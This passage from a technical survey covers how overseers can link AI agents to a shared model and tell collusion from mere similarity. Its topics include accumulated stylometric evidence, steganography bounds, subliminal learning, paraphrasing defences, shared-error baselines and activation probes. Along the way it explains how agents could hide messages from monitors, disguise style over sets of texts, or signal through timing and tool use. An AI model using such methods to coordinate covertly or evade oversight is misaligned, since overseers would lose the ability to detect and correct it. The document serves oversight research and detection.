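Here P(t) is the probability of text t if the agents share a model, and Q(t) is its probability if they don't. Suppose one model uses a certain phrase in 30% of its texts, and other models use it in 10% of theirs. A text with the phrase gives log 3, or 1.10 nats, of evidence for that model. A text without it gives log(0.7/0.9), or −0.25 nats. Averaged over the model's own texts, the evidence is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15 nats per text.

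The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, as they are for two copies with the same weights, settings and context. Otherwise it is positive, and enough independent texts will reveal the difference, however small.

If the overseer fixes the false-positive rate and keeps adding texts, the miss rate (the share of true cases that the test fails to flag) falls roughly as exp(−nD), where n is the number of texts. Strictly, this D is the divergence in the other direction, the average evidence for innocence in an innocent text, but the two are equal in the bell-curve case. With 0.5 nats per text and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test misses 91% of true cases after one text, 20% after ten and 0.7% after 23. The formula would give about 0.001% for 23 texts, so it is useful for judging how fast the miss rate eventually falls, but not for estimating the miss rate itself.

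*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to telling machine text from human text. It measures the difference between the two by the total variation distance δ, the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If δ is 0.1, even the best possible test on a single text has an AUROC of only about 0.6. In the paper's analysis, the number of independent texts needed to reach a given AUROC grows with 1/δ², so an analyst would need about four times as many texts after a rewrite that halves δ.

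In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, a second text would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else about the paired texts probably helped.

### Texts that are not independent

Agents' messages are rarely independent. Suppose two agents run on different models, but both operators demand the same brisk house style. That shared style biases every comparison between their messages towards "same author". Averaging over many texts cancels errors that differ from text to text, but not an error that all the texts share.

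If the scores follow bell curves and every pair of texts has the same correlation ρ, then n texts are worth only as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even at a correlation (ρ) of just 0.1, 23 texts provide only as much evidence as about 7 independent texts, and 100 texts only as much as about 9. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 here. At 0.5 nats each, the average total stays below 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 150. An overseer who started at odds of 1 to 10,000 would typically end up no better than 1 to 67, however much the agents wrote. Reaching the 10 to 1 odds in the earlier example took the equivalent of 23 independent texts, so the evidence would not normally be enough to reach them here.

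The greater danger is that an overseer adds up the scores as though the texts were independent. Suppose the overseer takes 100 texts and flags any pair of agents whose total passes 11.5 nats. If the texts were independent, the test would flag fewer than one innocent pair in a billion, but with a correlation of 0.1 it would flag about 3% of innocent pairs. The overseer would believe the odds were at least 10 to 1 that a flagged pair shared a model, when nearly all the flagged pairs were innocent.

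The ceiling of 10 applies only if every text is correlated with every other. Chakraborty and colleagues also analyse texts that fall into separate groups, such as sentences on the same topic, with dependence only inside each group. More texts still help, but more are needed when the groups are larger or the dependence is stronger. Suppose messages come in threads of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside a thread and none between threads. By the formula above, each thread is equivalent to 1.67 independent messages, so it takes 14 threads, or 70 messages, to match 23 independent messages.

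So an overseer gains more from ten messages on ten unrelated jobs than from fifty messages in one conversation. The overseer should also measure the correlation instead of guessing it. One way is to score pairs of agents known to run on different models but under the same instructions. If those pairs also build up large totals, the evidence is coming from the instructions.

### Disguise over many texts

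Experiments with human writers suggest how quickly evidence builds up. In *Keep It Private*, Bao and Carpuat (2024) took comments by 100 Reddit users and tried to identify each user among about 68,000, using other comments as reference. Their attributor was LUAR, one of the neural networks that Zeng and Nini used. It placed the right person among its top eight candidates 2% of the time with one unaltered comment per user, and 93% of the time with 16. Random guessing would succeed about once in 8,500 tries.

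After an automatic rewriter had disguised the comments, the figures were 0% and 4%. These may overstate the protection, because Bao and Carpuat had trained the rewriter against LUAR itself. The disguise also made a verifier based on character sequences less successful with two or four comments, but not with eight. However, the test included only pairs of collections by the same author, so a verifier that was more likely to label longer collections "same author" regardless of style would have scored just as well.

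*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) studied disguise that accounts for this accumulation. Most disguises treat each text separately, so a habit too faint to notice in any one text can still appear in all of them. Ma and colleagues compared this approach with a disguise chosen for a whole set of texts at once. They gave the attributor one set of posts by a Reddit user and had it look for a second set by the same person among 250 users. In the disguised conditions, both sets were disguised. The table shows how often the right user was among the attributor's top eight matches, where chance is 3.2%.

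| Version of the texts | 1 text | 16 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45.6 | 100 |
| Rewritten text by text | 14.5 | 75.1 |
| Disguised as a set | 3.6 | 60.7 |

Against the set-level disguise, the attributor did little better than guessing when it had one text, but it identified the right author most of the time when it had 16. Its accuracy on blog posts disguised as a set rose similarly, from 2.0% to 61.4%. A near-chance result on single texts is therefore poor evidence that a disguise has removed an author's habits.

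The set-level disguise held up better against verification than text-by-text rewriting did. Going from one text to 16 raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.67 with the set-level disguise, and from 0.53 to 0.86 with text-by-text rewriting. An AUROC of 0.67 is far too low to justify accusing anyone.

The attributor in the table was LUAR, which Ma and colleagues had also used to prepare the disguise. They therefore repeated the Reddit test with a simpler attributor that had not been used for the disguise and that counts short sequences of characters and words. It found the right user in 28.0% of cases with one unaltered text and 79.2% with 16. For texts disguised as a set, it did so in 6.4% of cases with one text and 22.4% with 16. Accuracy again rose with more texts, but an overseer with only this simpler tool would have missed most of the matches that LUAR found.

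Ma and colleagues warn that their set-level disguise may make an analyst more likely to mistakenly link a set of texts to other users with similar writing. An overseer's wrong match could then persist, or even look stronger, as more texts come in.

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) found the same growth when the task was to tell machine text from human text. They produced disguised machine text that all their detectors did badly on when given one text at a time. When the detectors averaged their scores over many texts from the same source, the difference from human text reappeared. Five blog posts were enough to reveal it, but on Reddit the disguise held for up to 50 comments. Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that anyone judging a student or an account should look at several pieces of writing, partly to avoid false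 accusations.

None of these three studies tested whether an analyst could link copies of a model to each other. Evidence should still build up over many texts, since that follows from the arithmetic, but the number of texts needed will probably differ.

### Links through content

Some of the linkage in Ma and colleagues' study may have come from subject matter. The Reddit posts were about money troubles, and the disguised versions were meant to preserve the original meaning. If someone mentions a parent's illness in several posts, the illness will still appear in faithful rewrites.

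Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on this kind of clue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They had language models extract what people had revealed about themselves, search for accounts with similar profiles, and reason about the best candidates. Stylometrists, by contrast, usually try to remove the effect of topic.

In one experiment, researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both the main film forum and smaller ones, and treated each user's posts in the two places as separate accounts. The profiles contained only film reviews, with titles, estimated ratings and dates. The method could leave an account unmatched, and the researchers set its threshold so that 90% of the matches it made were correct. At that setting, it linked the accounts of 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned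 ten or more.

Like habits of style, tastes in film are weak clues that add up. Thousands of people liked any given film, but few liked the same ten and disliked the same three. Rewording the reviews would change neither the titles nor the opinions. (Lermen and colleagues did not test disguised text, so this is an inference from what the method uses.)

These success rates may overstate how well matching works on people who are careful about anonymity. Two halves of one Reddit account are likely to resemble each other more than two accounts that somebody deliberately keeps separate. In another experiment, the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, but they could only use people who had publicly linked the two. They removed names and links first, but these people may still have written less guardedly than people who want to stay anonymous.

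Content can link texts by the same person because each person has one job, one family and one set of tastes, but most of what an AI agent writes about comes from its instructions and context. Two copies of a model that serve different customers may have no subject in common, while two agents on different models will share many if they have read the same file. A link through content is therefore mainly evidence of shared information. If one agent mentions a delivery date that apparently only another agent had seen, then however it words the message, either the information passed between them or both got it from a source the overseer doesn't know about.

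A little of what a model says does come from its weights. Parikh could identify models by their answers to questions such as "Name a sound", and Sun and colleagues' classifier still did far better than chance on summaries of a model's answers. Evidence from such preferences could build up over many open-ended texts, and it would survive rewording. But instructions leave agents few free choices in routine work, so an overseer might need a long time to collect enough evidence.

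### Many comparisons

Comparing two accounts becomes more reliable when there are more texts from each, but the number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of accounts. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts. Ten are run by copies of one model, and the other 990 belong to different people. An overseer who looks for the copies by comparing every pair of accounts has 1,000 × 999 / 2, or 499,500, pairs to check.

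With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test wrongly links about 500 pairs. The ten copies form 45 pairs, and if the test finds 80% of them, it correctly links 36. Only 36 of about 536 flagged pairs, or 7%, are therefore real, even though the test is good by most standards. Before any evidence, the odds that a random pair are both copies are about 1 to 11,000, which is why the earlier example started at 1 to 10,000.

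For 90% of the flagged pairs to be real, the test could make only about four false links, a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 125,000. In the bell-curve example with 0.5 nats per text, if the texts are independent, an overseer needs about 16 of them to find 80% of true pairs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and only about 27 to find as many at the stricter rate. But if the texts have a correlation of 0.1, the test would find at most about 12% of true pairs at the stricter rate, however many texts there were.

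An overseer who suspects a particular model can test each account against reference texts from that model, which takes 1,000 tests instead of 499,500. At the same error rates, the overseer would find eight of the ten copies and wrongly flag about one person. With ten candidate models to test, false alarms would rise to about ten, and fewer than half of the flagged accounts would be copies.

The pattern of links also helps, because real links bunch together when each copy matches most of the others. The ten copies form 120 groups of three. If the test misses pairs independently, it would link all three accounts to each other in about 61 of those groups. If false links were also independent, we would expect fewer than one such triangle among all the other accounts in the forum, but false links bunch together too. People who learned English at the same school may write alike, and Sun and colleagues'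 classifier attributed most of one unfamiliar model's texts to the same wrong model. A cluster deserves a closer look, but it could easily be a group of similar writers.

Rare matches are a problem for content-based methods as well. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of proposed matches that are right:

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. Of those accounts, the method links a share r to the right account and a share w to a wrong one. Of the accounts without a match, it links a share f to some account anyway. When π is small, the result depends almost entirely on f.

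Using this formula, they estimate that one version of their method would find 9% of true matches at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. For that, f must be about one in a million or less. Their test included about 5,000 accounts without a match, so the method must have linked none of them to anyone to produce this estimate. But zero errors in 5,000 tries is still compatible with a true error rate of about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the proposed matches would be right. The result is promising, but a much larger test is needed to support it.

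The number of candidates matters less than one might expect. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 90% precision, they found 68.3% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. But every profile in this test had a true match, so the results don't show how well the method works when true matches are rare.

Repeating a test each time a new message arrives is another form of many comparisons, since it gives an innocent pair repeated chances to look guilty. If the likelihood ratio is calculated correctly, the chance that an innocent pair's ratio ever reaches 100,000 is at most 1 in 100,000, however long the overseer watches. This protection doesn't extend to a test that allows 0.1% false positives each time, or to a ratio that treats correlated texts as independent.

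On a platform where most accounts are AI agents, it may not be rare for two accounts to run on the same model. If four models each run a quarter of the agents, about a quarter of all pairs share a model. Most of the pairs that a good test links would then really share a model, but that would give the overseer little reason to suspect any particular pair of coordinating. To find the few pairs that are, the overseer would have to look at what the agents do.

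## Hidden signals in ordinary-looking text

An overseer who has linked two accounts to one model still doesn't know whether the accounts are passing messages to each other. A writer hides the existence of a message by staying close to what readers expect, because anything odd invites a second look. This differs from hiding authorship, which involves moving away from the writer's usual habits.

Encryption keeps the content of an email secret, but an overseer can still see that the email contains a secret.

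### The prisoners' problem

The field's standard example comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two accomplices in prison want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, but he reads every one and will punish them if he finds anything in code, so they need to write letters that convey the plan but look innocent to him.

The hidden content comes at a price. Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, sums up the earlier paper's result for messages that include a safeguard against forgery. Such a message can carry some hidden bits without any change to its visible content, but each hidden bit makes the safeguard one bit weaker. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.)

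With AI agents, the prisoners are two copies of a model, the warden is the overseer, and the letters are the messages they exchange for their work. Human prisoners usually have to agree on a code in advance, but copies may need less preparation because they have the same weights and tend to read a text in the same way. The overseer, though, has more options than the warden, such as giving a message to a third copy and watching what it does.

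### A limit on every detector that reads only the text

In 2004 Cachin defined how well a message is hidden by comparing two probability distributions, P for ordinary text and Q for text that carries a message. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average evidence that an ordinary text gives of being ordinary. A hiding scheme is ε-secure if:

D(P‖Q) ≤ ε

This limits every detector that sees only the text, however clever it is. A detector sorts texts into flagged and unflagged, and sorting cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. Suppose a detector never flags ordinary text. All ordinary texts then go unflagged, as does a share β of the texts with messages, which is the detector's miss rate. For this flagged-or-not result the divergence is log₂(1/β), and it cannot exceed ε:

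log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, so β ≥ 2^(−ε)

If ε is 0.01 bits, β is at least 2^(−0.01), or 0.993, so the detector misses at least 99.3% of the messages. By the same argument, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary texts can still catch at most about 2.7% of the messages. If the divergence is zero, no detector that reads only the text can do better than guessing.

The protection weakens as the sender produces more texts. Divergences add up over independent texts, so 100 texts at 0.01 bits each come to 1 bit, and the guaranteed miss rate for the whole set falls to 50%. For 1,000 texts, the guaranteed rate is about 0.1%. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and notes that a sender can lower the divergence only by sending less hidden information.

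That trade-off offers limited reassurance, because one bit may be enough to cause harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that agents with enough shared background can each work out which single fact is most worth sending, and then need to send only that. In the earlier example, the hotel's agent only had to convey whether the hotel would accept a lower price. Limiting how much information leaks therefore doesn't limit how much harm it can do. The argument is theoretical and the paper includes no experiments, but it may be especially relevant to copies of one model, which presumably share more background than most pairs of agents.

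### Where agents and overseers depart from the theorem

The 99.3% figure applies only if the sender reduces the divergence to 0.01 bits, and Cachin's theorem does not show that any particular agent can do this. A sender that misjudges what ordinary text looks like leaves a larger divergence and is easier to catch.

The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution of ordinary text, P. The bound holds even for a detector that knows P and Q exactly, so an overseer who knows less will usually do worse than the bound allows. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody can know P for a model's written reasoning. To collect examples of innocent reasoning, an overseer would first have to know which reasoning is innocent, and what counts as normal varies a lot between models. Access to the weights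 doesn't fully solve this. An overseer can use them to compute how likely a copy is to write a given text, but that probability already reflects any signals the copy tends to send. The overseer still doesn't know how likely the text would be without those signals.

Cachin's detector only reads messages, while a real overseer can also change a message before delivering it or watch what the recipient does next. But agents can put signals outside the text, such as in the timing of their messages or their use of tools, and a bound on text does not cover those.

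Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what a message does for its recipient. They compare the recipient with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any private code. Suppose both choose correctly 50% of the time without the message. With it, the recipient is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The recipient has gained 40 points and the sentinel 10. The normalised gap is:

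1 − (sentinel's gain / recipient's gain) = 1 − 10/40 = 0.75

The sentinel then misses three quarters of the message's usefulness. In an experiment with models trained to use a private convention, Anwar and colleagues measured a gap of 0.92 when the sentinel lacked this training, and about zero when the sentinel was identical to the recipient.

For an overseer of copies, a fresh copy of the recipient is a convenient sentinel because it is exactly as capable. It should reveal a code that two agents settled on in their earlier messages, since it hasn't read them. But if the code comes from the weights, the fresh copy can decode it too and the gap between recipient and sentinel falls to zero, so the overseer should also try a different model.

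The test also detects hidden information only if the overseer chooses a task that the information helps with and the recipient uses it during the test, instead of saving it for later or deliberately doing badly. A less capable sentinel can produce a gap even when nobody has hidden anything.

### Subliminal learning

There is good evidence that a model can absorb something from the text of a near-copy that other readers miss, but the evidence comes from training. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

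1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and continues lists of random-looking numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student", which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

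The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student named the cat 87% of the time when training changed only a very small add-on to its weights, but 3% of the time when training could change all of its weights.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model. Some later results support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from preferences to a skill, counting the letters in words. A Qwen student trained on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 in a second version of the experiment. A student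 built on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base model helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what teacher and student had in common. In the table, "Runs" is the percentage of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. "Rise" is the median increase, among those students only, in the probability of naming that animal, in percentage points. "Different data" means the same data in a different order for Pythia and a different collection of texts for OLMo.

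| Teacher and student | Pythia: runs | Pythia: rise | OLMo: runs | OLMo: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 | 86 | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47 | 6.0 | 37 | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16 | 1.9 | 48 | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 | 37 | 2.5 |

The medians overstate the typical effect, especially between different models, because they leave out the students that failed to beat the controls. The advantage of a shared model also depends on what the student learns from. When students learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities instead of its finished text, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's model.

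How often the biased teacher uses each number carries part of the preference. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched only these frequencies. The lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Subliminal learning can depend heavily on the system prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With a system prompt that named it ChatGPT during both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers. With no system prompt during testing, it did so in at most 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. That conclusion is too strong, because Tang and colleagues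 produced the effect while training all the weights, and Feng and colleagues found that doing so mainly takes far more data. But the dependence on the system prompt is a good reason not to expect a preference to show up under every persona.

Subliminal learning changes a student model's weights as it trains on thousands of examples, which doesn't happen when running copies send each other messages. It matters to an overseer mainly if a developer later trains a model on the agents' output. The new model may then acquire a preference even if every visible mention of it was deleted from that output.

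### Paraphrasing by the overseer

Training can also teach models to signal to each other while they run. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) showed that training that rewards the wrong thing can unintentionally produce hidden signalling. Anwar and colleagues describe language models' ability to conceal messages as "nascent", based on evaluations up to early 2026 of models much weaker than today's.

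One defence is for the overseer to rewrite each message before delivering it. The recipient still gets the visible meaning but loses anything that depended on the exact wording. Postal censors did this in wartime. In a well-known story, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The rewrite had evidently removed a signal the recipient was expecting.

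Paraphrasing weakens signals that depend on a text's form much more than those that depend on its meaning. Mathew and colleagues found paraphrasing "not fully effective".

Heavier rewriting also damages honest messages. Anwar and colleagues compared a gentle and an aggressive paraphraser on summaries of loan applications. A language model judged that the gentle one had damaged the content of 3% of the summaries and the aggressive one 16%. One rewrite turned a year's expenses into a month's. Exact figures often became vague phrases, which tended to make bad financial news less noticeable. Another model decided on the applications using summaries that contained no hidden signal. It rejected 67% of the applications it should have rejected when it read the originals, and 59% when it read the aggressive rewrites. It accepted slightly more of those it should have accepted, 74% instead of 71%.

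Paraphrasing can also test for hidden content, but the result is hard to interpret. Anthropic used it to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had learned to hide useful content in its written reasoning. The method is to train one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase. If both copies learn to solve problems equally well, any hidden content probably contributed little. But Anwar and colleagues point out that the copies would also do equally well if the paraphrase preserved the hidden content, or if neither copy learned to use it. A difference between the copies is ambiguous too, because the paraphrase may have removed ordinary reasoning steps.

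An overseer who paraphrases messages between two agents has the same difficulty. If the agents then cooperate less well, the paraphrasing may have removed a hidden signal, or it may have garbled an amount.

### How the two kinds of hiding interact

An agent that rewrites its own text to disguise its style can damage a hidden signal, just as an overseer's paraphrase can. If the hotel's agent relied on a particular sign-off and a new house style replaced it, the travel agency's agent would learn nothing about the price. A signal can survive a change of style if it depends on something else, such as what the agent reports or does. Stylometry would not detect such a signal, and it would remain even if every trace of the model's fingerprint were removed.

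Hiding a message and disguising style also conflict under Cachin's definition. Suppose an overseer knows which model an agent runs on and treats that model's usual output as ordinary text. A well-hidden message then has to keep the text close to that output, including the model's fingerprint. If the divergence from the usual output is zero, an attributor will identify the model exactly as often as it would without a message. Stylistic disguise moves the text away from the usual output, which makes it easier to single out, even if the overseer cannot tell whether it contains a message.

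This conflict weakens as ordinary text becomes more varied. On a platform where every agent has its own persona, an agent could write in an unfamiliar voice without standing out. A narrow, predictable message format makes departures easier to notice and leaves fewer free choices that could carry a signal. But Modarres and colleagues found that short, constrained messages are also the hardest to attribute to a particular model.

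Sending all messages through one editing model weakens signals hidden in the wording, but it also makes it harder to identify which model each agent runs on. An overseer can avoid this problem by delivering the edited messages and keeping the originals to identify the models.

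## How to tell coordination from similarity

An overseer who finds no hidden signal in two agents' messages can still look at what the agents do. If both approve the same faulty invoices, they may be working together, or they may just be similar, since copies of a model often reach the same decision without any contact.

Knowing whether two agents share an origin is not enough to tell whether they are colluding. To show coordination, an overseer needs evidence that two agents act together more than their similarity would explain.

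### Agreement without contact

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' answers resemble each other when a request has no right answer. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per model to each request, and compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Someone who saw that line on two accounts might assume that one had copied the other.

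Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Random pairs of answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a harder baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. But the original same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

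Coincidences can be very common on a particular topic. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Two agents that each did so with that probability would both choose the river about 65% of the time. (Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.)

Shared mistakes look more suspicious than shared answers, so teachers look for them when two pupils hand in similar tests. But different models can make the same mistakes without coordinating. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard,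 the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is again too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a company or an architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy, even between models that shared neither, so better models may well produce more coincidences that look suspicious. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. The models may have an undisclosed common origin, but their agreement isn't evidence of coordination, because each model was only answering a test.

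The same study simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. An applicant rejected by all 20 firms could reasonably suspect a blacklist, even though the firms had never been in contact.

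### Isolated copies as the baseline

Suppose two agents each check the same 200 invoices and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect both agents to be wrong on about 2 invoices (0.1 × 0.1 × 200). The overseer finds 12 invoices that both got wrong. With a 1% chance of a shared error on each invoice, 12 or more would occur about once in a million tries, so the overlap looks like strong evidence of coordination.

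But invoices are not equally difficult. Suppose every copy of the model gets 160 clear invoices right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 40 wrong. Each agent still makes 20 errors on average. Two copies with no contact would both be wrong on 25% of the confusing invoices (0.5 × 0.5), so they would share 10 errors on average, or 5% of all decisions. They would share 12 or more about 28% of the time, so finding 12 is unremarkable.

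In general, the expected number of shared errors for agents A and B without contact is:

expected shared errors = Σ a(t) · b(t)

The sum runs over all decisions t. Here a(t) is the probability that A gets decision t wrong when acting alone, and b(t) is the same probability for B. Multiplying the overall error rates gives the same result only if the two probabilities don't rise and fall together, and for copies of one model they almost always do.

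Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of shared errors in terms of the two overall error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between the errors:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the invoice example, this is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 0.05, so the isolated copies have a correlation of 0.44. Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations for 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. When they used a probe to read the judgements from the models' internal states, the average correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two agents each had an error rate of 10%, they would share about 8 errors in 200 cases at the first correlation and about 7 at the second. An overseer who expected 2 would routinely suspect innocent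 pairs, even when the agents came from different companies.

To estimate the baseline, the overseer can run fresh copies of each agent with the same model, settings, instructions and documents, but no messages from the other agent. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of a(t) and b(t) for every decision. The overseer can then check whether the real agents share more errors than the isolated copies do.

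An excess shows that contact made a difference, but the contact may have been proper. If B is supposed to send A a summary and the summary contains a wrong total, A may repeat the error without colluding. To check, the overseer could give an isolated copy of A the same total in a plain note. If the copy makes the same error, the summary's visible content is enough to explain it.

The baseline also subtracts any behavior that comes from the copies' shared weights. If every copy of a model is lenient towards work that resembles its own, the isolated copies will be lenient too, and the comparison will look normal. That result would correctly rule out an arrangement between the two agents, but the reviewer would still be too lenient. To detect the leniency, the overseer needs to compare the reviewer's decisions with the truth, or at least with another model's decisions.

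Often nobody knows which decisions were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both agents about contradictory statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its opposite. If both agents accept both statements, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors without an answer key, but it misses every case in which both agents accept only the false statement. The count also doesn't distinguish errors the agents coordinated from ones they made separately.

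### Tests for bidding rings

Competition authorities have a similar problem with building contracts. Two firms may submit similar bids because they colluded or because they pay the same price for asphalt. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, derived conditions that bids should satisfy if firms are really competing in an auction where the lowest sealed bid wins.

One condition is conditional independence, which means that one firm's bid should not help predict another's once an analyst has accounted for everything the firms publicly know about each other's costs, such as their distance from the site. The analyst predicts each bid from these costs and subtracts the prediction from the actual bid. If the differences for two firms rise and fall together across many contracts, the condition fails. This can happen when members of a ring submit deliberately high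 bids to make a rigged contract look contested.

The other condition is exchangeability, which means that a firm's bid depends only on costs, not on who its rivals are. A firm violates this condition if it bids aggressively against strangers but gently against one rival with similar costs.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to road-sealing contracts in the American Midwest. Most firms passed, but two pairs, involving three firms, failed at least one test. The owners of all three had previously been sanctioned for bid rigging. Yet when the researchers compared complete models of competition and collusion, using two industry experts' views on plausible profit margins, they found that competition was almost certain. They treat the tests as a first step that can justify an investigation, and none of their results as proof.

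Both conditions carry over to agents. For conditional independence, the task, instructions, documents and weights take the place of costs. An agent's leftover on a decision is its result (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) minus its predicted chance of error. Suppose two agents each have a 0.5 chance of error on a confusing invoice. The product of their leftovers is 0.25 if both err or neither does, and −0.25 if only one errs. Over many decisions, these products should average zero unless the agents are influencing each other. If the agents make 20 errors each and 12 are shared, the products add up to 2, which is the number of shared errors above the expected 10.

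To test for exchangeability, the overseer can change an agent's partner. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of agent B's work but only 70% of equally good work by agents on other models. The reviewer may just prefer text it finds predictable. To check, the overseer can give the reviewer equally good work by a fresh copy of B's model. If the reviewer approves 95% of that too, similarity explains the favouritism. If it favours only B, the two have probably developed an understanding. A competition authority can rarely run this experiment, because it can't replace one builder with an identical one that has never met the others.

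*Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) suggests that this advantage could matter a lot. It applied both tests to a known cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where every road builder helped rig every contract between 1999 and 2005. Yet 89% of the pairs passed the test of conditional independence and 68% passed the test of exchangeability. One likely reason is that there were no honest firms, so the rigged bids defined normal bidding. The conditional independence test did much better when Imhof kept only the contracts that one firm of the pair had won, with 69% of pairs failing it.

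An overseer who estimates normal behaviour from the agents' own records could make the same mistake. Estimating it from fresh copies avoids the mistake, unless the tendency to collude comes from training, in which case the fresh copies will also have that tendency.

Passing these tests does not prove innocence either. Bajari and Ye acknowledge that a clever cartel could satisfy both conditions. In an experiment reported by Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), Japanese firms that had been shown evidence of their own bid rigging later passed a test for it, apparently by concealing it. An overseer should therefore be careful about whom they tell when a test suggests coordination.

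### Probing a group of agents

An overseer who can read the agents' internal states has another kind of evidence. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues trained activation probes to detect collusion and built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test them. They define collusion as harmful action by a group whose members have communicated, including indirectly, by only watching each other's actions.

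The training part of NARCBench consists of committee meetings in which four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as which patient should receive a liver, and then vote. The 50 scenarios come from 17 fields. Each has one version in which all four agents are honest and another in which two have secret instructions to promote the worse option and can talk privately beforehand. Rose and colleagues discarded runs in which the pair had not clearly followed these instructions, which left 36 collusive runs and 50 honest ones.

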